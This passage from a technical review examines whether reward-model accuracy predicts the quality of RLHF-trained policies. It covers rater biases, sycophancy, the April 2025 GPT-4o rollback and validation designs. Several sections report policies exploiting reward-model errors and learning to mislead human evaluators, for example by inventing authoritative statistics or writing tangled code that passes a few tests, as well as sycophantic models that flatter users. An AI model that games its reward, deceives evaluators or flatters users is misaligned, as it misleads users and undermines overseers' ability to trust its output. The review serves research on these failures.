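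For comparison, the team also scored a rule that always picks the longer answer. Its accuracy was 59.8%, higher than that of three of the nine reward models. One of those three was OffsetBias, yet the policy trained with it was the fourth best. When the team adjusted the Arena ratings for style, accuracy on human preferences became a slightly weaker predictor, while accuracy at recognising correct answers to test questions predicted as well as before. Part of the original correlation may therefore arise because the reward models gave higher scores to the same styles that voters preferred.

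Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but the team had picked reward models that did well on it, so little real variation in that score remained. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspected this too, because scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for outside reward models than for their own.

Pairwise accuracy predicted the quality of the trained policy better than did a plausible alternative, how well the reward model reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 chatbots. That measure had almost no correlation with policy quality. Skywork Gemma came closest to the human ranking, but it had the lowest pairwise accuracy of the nine reward models and produced one of the weakest policies. DPO training in this experiment needed a reward model that could tell a good answer from a bad one by the same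 chatbot, and a reward model can learn which chatbots are good overall without being able to do this.

The correlation was strongest, at 0.80, when the team used each reward model's accuracy near its weakest category of prompts instead of its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. Nine data points are too few to establish this as a rule, so it needs further testing.

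### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further than any of these studies in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, concluding that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5 to write long answers to factual questions, with reward models that judged relevance, factuality or completeness. They stopped the reward models' training at different points to get accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model below the top of its accuracy range.

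That isn't surprising if many reward models are about equally good. If ten of them would train equally good policies and the results differ only by luck, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. To show that higher accuracy does harm, researchers would have to repeat the runs and find that policies reliably get worse as accuracy rises.

The grading adds more noise. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, and their accuracies (70%, 78% and 71%) were only about as high as those of the best reward models in the experiment.

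Chen and colleagues tried to explain this result by examining the rewards that the policies received during training. On relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one. On factuality its rewards were higher but less varied, and on completeness they were lower but more varied, so no single pattern accounts for all three. The study shows that the most accurate checkpoint does not necessarily train the best policy, though Chen and colleagues note that it covers one dataset and one reward model architecture.

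### Correct choices for bad reasons

The clearest case of accuracy failing to predict the trained model's quality involves generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment of two answers before choosing one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were almost identical: 74.7% vs. 74.1%, 88.5% vs. 87.9%, and 65.1% vs. 65.2%. It then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved only with Qwen3-14B as the reward model. With RRM-32B, its scores on outside tests collapsed.

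The written assessments suggested that a reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In one invented example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers a kind answer to a clinical one, but only because the kind one has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of being kind.

To measure how often this happens, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each test pair and check whether the reward model's explanation included the same decisive points. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

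The team then counted a choice as right only if the reason for it was also right. Across seven reward models, this stricter score correlated with the average result of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 for ordinary accuracy.

The correlation of 0.37 is based on only seven reward models, and its 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88, so it doesn't show that accuracy is a poor predictor. One run also accounts for most of the gap between accuracy and the stricter score. Among the other six reward models, whose results the paper lists in full, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.81 with the policies' average score, not far below the stricter score's 0.90. For accuracy on the other two benchmarks, the correlations are 0.66 and 0.65.

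The collapse with RRM-32B matters even if it is an outlier, because a collapse is what a developer most wants to foresee. The stricter score gave warning of it, while accuracy did not. However, the stricter score works only for reward models that write explanations, and it relies on Gemini both to write the reference reasons and to compare them. Two of the seven reward models had also been trained with rewards for matching reasons, so tests on reward models from other developers would be more convincing.

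### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Measure of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Best-of-n | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
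| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven public tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine public tests | 0.72 (−0.72 without the three weakest) |
| Chen and colleagues | Checkpoints for three tasks | PPO | Other reward models | Not given; best results below top accuracy |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight public tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of accuracies in each study. A correlation depends on how widely the reward models are spread as well as on how closely results follow accuracy. If the points scatter evenly around a straight line, and a second study covers only a fraction k of the first one's spread in accuracy, its correlation will be

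r in the narrower study = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

If the correlation is 0.87, halving the spread of the reward models' accuracies lowers it to 0.66, and cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.40, even though each point of accuracy still predicts the same change in the trained model's quality. The seven reward models in *R-Align* score between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, while Malik and colleagues included some that scored below chance. The two studies could therefore report very different correlations even if they were measuring the same underlying relation.

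Range can't explain everything, because Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models for best-of-16 and PPO and found a weaker link between accuracy and results for PPO. Best-of-16 can only choose among answers the original policy writes, while PPO keeps changing the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that were too rare to appear in any test set. Wen and colleagues also found a weaker link for PPO. It weakened further as they had GPT-4o paraphrase more of the test prompts, while the link for best-of-n changed much less. Matching the subject of the test pairs to that of the prompts didn't help with PPO as it did with best-of-n. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results on maths prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because training on one type of prompt affects the policy's answers to the others.

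The DPO experiment with human votes resembles best-of-n more than PPO in this respect. Each chosen answer was the one a reward model scored highest among 16 from the original policy, and the reward models never scored anything the policy wrote later in training. The experiment was therefore unlikely to expose a dangerous blind spot in a reward model. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different properties in a reward model.

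How well accuracy predicts quality also depends on how quality is measured. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the proxies and the gold model were near-copies, so they probably shared flaws that the gold scores could not reveal. Frick and colleagues took both their test labels and their final votes from visitors to the same website. This fairly tests whether accuracy predicts what those visitors like, but it leaves out the difference between labellers and final judges that a developer with a small pool of contractors would face. Public maths and coding tests measure skills instead, and a reward model can make a policy more popular with voters without improving its maths.

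Finally, the reward model has to suit the policy. Wen and colleagues started the policy and all the reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so their experiment doesn't include the kind of mismatch that spoiled five of the 17 PPO runs. Their results give only slight support to the idea that measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers would solve this problem. When all the test answers came from the policy's starting model, the correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original answers. For best-of-n, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64.

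How well accuracy predicted results depended more on the quality of the test answers than on their source. Accuracy was most predictive on pairs of very good and middling answers for PPO, and on pairs of middling and poor answers for best-of-n. This fits the idea that a strongly optimised policy depends on how well the reward model scores the best answers.

### Accuracy as a filter

Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model. Malik and colleagues' benchmark takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, far less than a PPO run. Among the twelve policies in their experiment's matched groups, the three worst were trained with the three lowest-scoring reward models. The best-of-16 results show the same pattern across 113 reward models, and it doesn't require a perfect match of lineage. Under the noise model, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles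 the true gain from selection.

The flat results among good reward models can count in favour of this use. Nine matched reward models with scores from 50% to 69% all trained policies within 1.2 points of each other. If that holds generally, a developer choosing among matched reward models above the threshold loses little by picking the wrong one, and doesn't need a more precise measurement. Developers can also avoid the failures caused by a mismatch. Malik and colleagues advise them to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished model.

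### Accuracy as a ranking

The case against accuracy is that developers rarely need to tell a sound reward model from one trained on reversed labels, which is the kind of choice it handles well. They usually have several candidates that have all passed a basic test, and they want to know which to use. Accuracy can mislead them here, because whatever raises the score may also make the reward model unsuitable for training. Using the most accurate of the 17 reward models for PPO would have improved the policy from 54.1 to 54.5, while using the one that trained the best policy would have improved it to 60.7. Choosing by benchmark accuracy would therefore have achieved about 6% of the available gain.

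The developer also can't count on noticing the mistake during training. In the run that collapsed under RRM-32B, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse. Accuracy before training had looked good too, and those are the two numbers a developer would normally watch. Calibration error didn't predict results well either, at least in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where its correlation was only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results.

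This evidence gives a developer good reason to discard a reward model that does badly on a suitable test, but little reason to prefer one at 76% to one at 74% before training a policy with each. The right cutoff for discarding is less certain. Only one of the matched reward models in the PPO experiment scored between 22% and 50%, so the gains might level off anywhere in the upper part of that range. The cutoff would also differ on a pairwise test, where random guessing scores 50%, and for a policy that starts out stronger than Tulu.

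## Can raters and reward model agree and both be wrong?

If most raters fall for the same kind of bad answer, a reward model that also scores that kind of answer higher will fit the training labels better and do better on the test. Suppose that 10% of pairs set a confident wrong answer against a correct but hesitant one, and 70% of raters pick the wrong one. On the other 90% of pairs, 80% of raters pick the better answer. A reward model that always scores the better answer higher agrees with the raters on 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75% of pairs. One that differs only in scoring the confident wrong answers higher agrees on 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79%. If both models score the same 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is 1.9 points, so the worse model would be clearly ahead. A larger test would make its lead more certain.

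Splitting the data differently doesn't expose errors that raters and the reward model share. A rater-disjoint split removes the effect of habits peculiar to individual raters, but here the new raters have the same weakness as the old ones. Correcting for label noise doesn't expose these errors either, because the correction treats the majority's choice as correct.

Raters may also quickly pick an answer that they would reject after thinking it over or acting on it, or they may want something different than the system's users do. A fact-checker could catch false answers but not these problems. To find hasty choices, we need the raters' judgement after they have had time to reconsider or act on the answer, and we can only tell whether raters differ from users by comparing their choices.

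### Confidence hides mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. The researchers gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Compared with answers written without an instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

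Other crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias. But in a separate experiment on 900 answers, factual errors lowered the quality rating much less than refusing to answer did. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the raters marked down answers taken from a different prompt more than 97% of the time.

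Recent reward models have a similar preference for answers without hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. The experiment involved no raters, so it can't show whether the models learned this preference from people.

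The team reduced the bias without retraining. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activations on hedged and unhedged answers, and removed that component before computing the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and after, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have noticed neither the bias nor its reduction.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of what a reward model learns is a preference for long answers. On one dataset, WebGPT, which contains about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, always picking the longer answer matched the raters 55.7% of the time, and a trained reward model matched them only 61.5% of the time. When the team removed training pairs until raters preferred the longer answer no more often than the shorter one, the reward model's accuracy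 fell to 52.6%.

The team also added training pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to some other prompt. Accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, but the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Two reward models with nearly the same held-out agreement therefore differed greatly in how much they would reward padding.

PPO against the ordinary reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. To find out what else had improved, Singhal and colleagues compared the scores of answers of similar length from before and after training. Improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in score. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% when a stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length. On two datasets without direct rater labels,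 the share was 53% for the one based on StackExchange votes and 27% for the one based on automatic labels.

Evaluating the finished policy might not reveal the problem either. A policy trained with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length beat the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also have favored longer responses.

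Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems and had a language model expand them from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the short solutions over wrong answers, but it picked the long ones far more often. Several newer models were less likely to pick a correct solution if it was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias can redirect optimisation towards others, and that correcting for length is most likely to affect sycophancy and expressed confidence.

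### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness comparisons behind Anthropic's early assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A simple regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost matching the 72% of Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

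The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The team made the test deliberately severe by picking each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model.

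Fein and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer reward models. They used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the RewardBench 2 leader did so 31% of the time. Removing a single component of the activations didn't solve the problem, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

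Human raters may contribute less to sycophancy than the early work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers validated users' claims in three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it was appropriate. A reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

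### Biases the raters don't share

New human labels can expose the reward model biases that human raters don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

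Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The models also preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, though not always on the same pairs. Collecting more human labels on pairs like these would therefore reveal the models' bias toward jargon, but the labels would mostly agree with the models' preference for lists, whether or not lists make the answers more useful.

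A slight bias in the training labels may become a strong one in the reward model. When only one answer in a Skywork training pair contained jargon, that answer was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but an earlier reward model, ArmoRM, labelled most of the Skywork data, so the bias may not have come from people.

### When training misleads the evaluators

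Raters' mistakes may also become more common as a policy learns what persuades them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers. In one task, a policy was given a story of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two options, and had to choose one and argue for it. The other task was programming. They trained the policies with PPO, then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes for each, while the 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

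| Task | Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

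Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate, if at all. The trained policies invented statistics that looked authoritative and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators tried. The programmers evaluating the code even spent slightly longer on the answers written after training.

If this happens in practice, it weakens a common remedy for distribution shift, which is to collect new labels on the trained policy's answers. The new labels would contain more errors than the old ones, and a reward model retrained on them could agree with the raters just as often as before.

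However, the experiment has serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for the reading task and found that the reward models never saw the story. The policy saw only an opening fragment, which was too short to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to sound convincing. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

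Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. The original figures show that trained answers can fool motivated people, but they probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF would do so.

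### Quick choices and considered ones

A rater who judges advice on the spot can't know how it will turn out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot took the user's side in one condition but not in the other. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A second experiment, in which 804 people read answers about imaginary conflicts, found effects in the same direction.

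A preference label would record the higher rating but not the damage to the relationship. Still, Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the answers again later, so the study can't show that they would have changed their minds.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs or values, or by leading them to act against those values. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but the team notes that the high ratings might instead reflect a lasting wish to defer to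 the AI. They also found that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

Asking for feedback later could help. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they rate it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, policies trained on this feedback served users' interests better than those trained on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. The method depends on simulating the consequences well, which is harder for a family quarrel than for a simple purchase.

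### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

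The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separated the causes.

Before the release, results on the usual tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. A small group of users also tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Such tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because of the users' reactions.

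The A/B test avoided many of the weaknesses of held-out agreement. The judges were real users who wrote their own prompts and saw answers from the new policy itself. It still failed to catch the model's sycophancy, because users' immediate reactions favoured the same flaw that training on thumbs-up ratings had probably encouraged. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

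### Raters who are unlike the users

Raters can make careful, accurate choices and still not represent the model's users. About 40 contractors labeled the data for InstructGPT. By April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI conceded that no single default personality could suit them all.

Whether raters prefer the more validating answer can depend a lot on who the raters are, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets show. The datasets are HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values and labelled by people in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

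| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On wrong moral claims, Arena voters clearly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. A reward model that learned to favour validating such claims would agree more often with held-out Arena preferences and slightly less often with Community Alignment's. In Arena, the preference for validation was stronger on high-stakes claims than on low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was weaker (2.9 versus 12.5).

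Part of the gap comes from ties, since the two answers were equally validating in 70% of Community Alignment pairs but only 40% of HH-RLHF pairs. Without the ties, the more validating answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. We can't attribute the remaining difference to the raters alone, because the datasets also had different prompts, answers and instructions. Isolating the raters' effect would require showing each group the same pairs. The pooled figures also don't show how much the five countries differ.

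Reweighting the test results to match the mix of users works only if the raters include enough people from each group. If a group supplied no labels, its preferences affect neither the reward model nor the test.

### When the raters' choice is a good target

On matters of taste, such as the tone of a birthday poem, people's preferences are close to what the developer wants to measure. If the raters resemble the poem's readers, there is no separate fact for them to get wrong. The same may be true of lists, where Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models mostly agreed with people. Raters are still useful on factual questions. In the misconception experiment, most of them preferred an explained correction to a persuasive falsehood.

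Better instructions and better raters can narrow the gap on factual questions. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and trained, knowledgeable annotators would partly fix the problems they found, though some ambiguity would remain. Time also matters. The correct answers in the reading task came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Evaluators who had three minutes were wrong on more than 40% of judgements, even before the policy was trained with PPO.

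Skilled raters can still be fooled, as the programmers in that study were even though they could write their own tests. Experts help most when they have the time and information to check an answer, and they don't need to relabel everything. In the example at the start of this section, experts could relabel only the 100 pairs with a confident wrong answer. If they always chose correctly, the better reward model's agreement would rise from 75% to 82%, and the other's would fall from 79% to 72%.

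## Which validation designs tell us more?

A random split keeps the raters, prompts and answer sources the same. Other designs deliberately change them or optimize a policy for high scores. Some reuse labels the developer already has, while others need new labels or a full training run.

### Holding out whole groups

To measure how a reward model does on new raters, a developer splits the raters, rather than the comparisons, into training and test groups. A common procedure is to form several groups and hold out each in turn, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT's raters. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), a study of how people judge images, used ten groups and excluded the held-out raters from every training step, including the one that produced numerical descriptions of the images. A stricter test in that study also held out some of the images.

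A developer can do the same with preference pairs by holding out both raters and prompts. If the developer holds out 20% of each and raters judged random prompts, only 4% of comparisons have both a new rater and a new prompt, and 64% remain for training. The other 32% can be split into two more tests, one with new raters on familiar prompts and one with familiar raters on new prompts.

The developer can group similar prompts by topic or source and hold out whole groups, as in InstructGPT's split by customer. The developer can also split by time, training on comparisons collected before some date and testing on later ones. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect new Chatbot Arena votes at any time, with current chatbots and users. A later test set changes prompts, answers and raters together, so the developer can't tell which change lowered the accuracy, but it resembles the data the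 reward model will score next.

Holding out the models that wrote the answers uses up more data, because each pair contains answers from two models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference contains answers from 17 models. If every combination of two models were equally common, holding out three models would leave 67% of the pairs for training, and only 2% of the pairs would have both answers from held-out models. Another option, which requires no retraining, is to report accuracy separately for each model that wrote answers. Wen and colleagues built four test sets of this kind. Accuracy on answers by Vicuna, an early open chatbot, had the highest correlation of the four with best-of-n results (0.70) and the lowest with PPO results (0.53), so the most useful model to test on depends on how the developer will use the reward model.

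These splits require more training runs but no new labels. The developer should also run a random split with the same amount of training data, because a low score on a held-out group may just mean that the group's pairs are hard. The number of groups limits the precision. Suppose five large groups score 66%, 68%, 70%, 71% and 75% when held out. The mean is 70%, but with only five groups the 95% margin of error is about 4.2 points, and collecting more labels from the same people would hardly reduce it.

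### Several labels per pair

If five or more people label each test pair, the developer can compare the reward model's predicted probability with the share of raters who chose each answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the squared difference:

error = average of (predicted share preferring A − actual share preferring A)²

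The measure was defined for a set of reward models that vote on each pair, but it also works for a single reward model if its Bradley–Terry probability is used as the prediction. Unlike accuracy, it penalises a prediction near 0 or 1 when people are evenly split on the pair.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the error is biased when it comes from a sample of raters. If a share p of the whole pool prefers A and n raters label the pair, then on average

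measured error = true error + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose 70% of the rater pool prefers A and the reward model predicts 70%. Its true squared error is zero, but its measured squared error averages 0.07 with three raters and 0.021 with ten. This excess is the same for every reward model tested on those labels, so on average it doesn't change their ranking. The developer can remove it by subtracting v(1 − v)/(n − 1) from the measured squared error for each pair, where n is the number of raters and v is the share of them who prefer A.

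Accuracy can miss differences in how well a model's uncertainty tracks disagreement among raters, as an experiment on a related task shows. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the majority label matched the majority on 76.9% of test items, and models trained on the full split of votes did so on 77.8%, a difference that chance could explain. But the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.49 for models trained on the majority label and 0.64 for those trained on the full split. The conclusions held when Kohli scored the models against 20 annotators whose labels were not used in training.

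Kohli also varied the number of labels per training item. About ten labels gave most of the improvement in matching how votes were split, while learning which items people disagree on took 20 to 50. These numbers are only rough guides for a preference test set, because the task had three possible labels and the experiment varied the number of training labels.

For a fixed number of labels, collecting several per pair makes the estimate of ordinary accuracy less precise. With 2,000 labels on 2,000 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 2.0 points. With five labels on each of 400 pairs, the margin is 3.1 points if two raters agree 73% of the time. A developer can avoid the expense of collecting labels by starting from public data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* takes its vote shares from datasets including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

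### Labels on the policy's own answers

The direct way to measure accuracy on the current policy's answers is to sample two answers to each of several hundred prompts, ask raters to choose, and compute the reward model's agreement on those pairs alone. Anthropic did this for its early assistant as the policies improved. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of test pairs from the original models, 70% of pairs involving best-of-n selection and 67% of pairs from RLHF-trained policies.

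That reward model had trained on data from all three sources, so unfamiliar answers probably don't explain the whole decline. Better answers are also closer in quality and harder for people to rank. Having several raters label each of a few pairs would help separate the two causes, because it would show whether raters also agreed with each other less often. Labels go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer has to buy new ones after each round of training.

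### The two-halves test

The same Anthropic team devised a test of overoptimisation that needs no new labels. It split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained a policy with reinforcement learning against the first reward model and scored the policy's answers with the second throughout training. Both scores should rise together if the policy is really improving, but the first model's score should rise faster if the policy is exploiting errors specific to that model.

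The team trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed closely early in training. Later the second reward model gave the lower score, though the gap was smaller when the reward models were larger. A developer can use the appearance of this gap as a warning to stop training or collect new labels.

The test misses errors that both reward models share. Both halves of the data come from the same raters, so if those raters overrate long answers, both scores will rise as the policy pads its answers. The team called the results inconclusive for this reason. When its crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy directly, the improvement they reported didn't match the reward model's prediction.

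Splitting the data by rater would make the test stricter, because each rater's habits would then affect only one of the two reward models. Starting the two from different pretrained models should also help, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining share more of their errors. A reward model trained on half the data is likely to be weaker than the final one, so the scores may diverge earlier than they would in the real run.

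### Choosing the best of many answers

When a program can check answers, as in maths and coding, a developer doesn't need raters to test how well a reward model picks correct answers. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five public tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt. They dropped prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of a model's answers were correct, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

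The result is a best-of-k curve. For each k from 1 to 32, it gives the chance that the reward model's favourite among k random answers is correct. The developer doesn't have to draw random subsets, because the ranking of all n answers determines the average. The answer ranked r-th is the favourite in this share of the subsets of size k:

C(n − r, k − 1) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these shares for the correct answers gives one point on the curve.

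The shape of the curve can reveal an error that has little effect on pairwise accuracy. Suppose 16 of 32 answers are correct, and the reward model ranks one wrong answer first, then all the correct ones, then the other wrong ones. It orders 94% of the correct–wrong pairs properly. The curve starts at 50%, rises to 84% at k = 4, falls back to 50% at k = 16 and reaches zero at k = 32. Frick and colleagues record the highest and final points of each curve, and a final point below the highest indicates overoptimisation. They saw such declines for many reward models on the coding test.

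Their coding test also exposes reward models that rely on length. When they paired correct answers with incorrect ones, always picking the longer answer was right only 31% of the time on this test. The best reward model they tested, Athene 70B, averaged 69% over the five subjects.

A curve that stops at 32 samples gives little information about rare errors. An answer that the policy produces once in 1,000 tries appears among 32 samples only 3% of the time, but a long reinforcement-learning run could make it common. The method also requires answers that a program can check, so it doesn't cover advice or tone.

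### Scoring the weakest category

Frick and colleagues also tested a different way to combine accuracies on the same benchmark. They divided the human comparisons into categories such as hard prompts, coding and maths, and rescaled the accuracies so that the mean and spread across reward models were the same in every category. They then summarised each model by a score near the bottom of its range instead of its average. For nearly every measure they tried, this low score predicted the trained policies' ratings better than the average did, but they had only nine policies to test it on.

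The lowest category score is misleading when categories are small. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 70% in each of six categories, and each category has 300 test pairs. On average, its lowest category score will be about 3.4 points below 70% by chance alone. The developer should therefore give each category enough pairs to keep this gap small, and relabel a sample from the weakest category before concluding that the weakness is real.

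### More answers or more prompts

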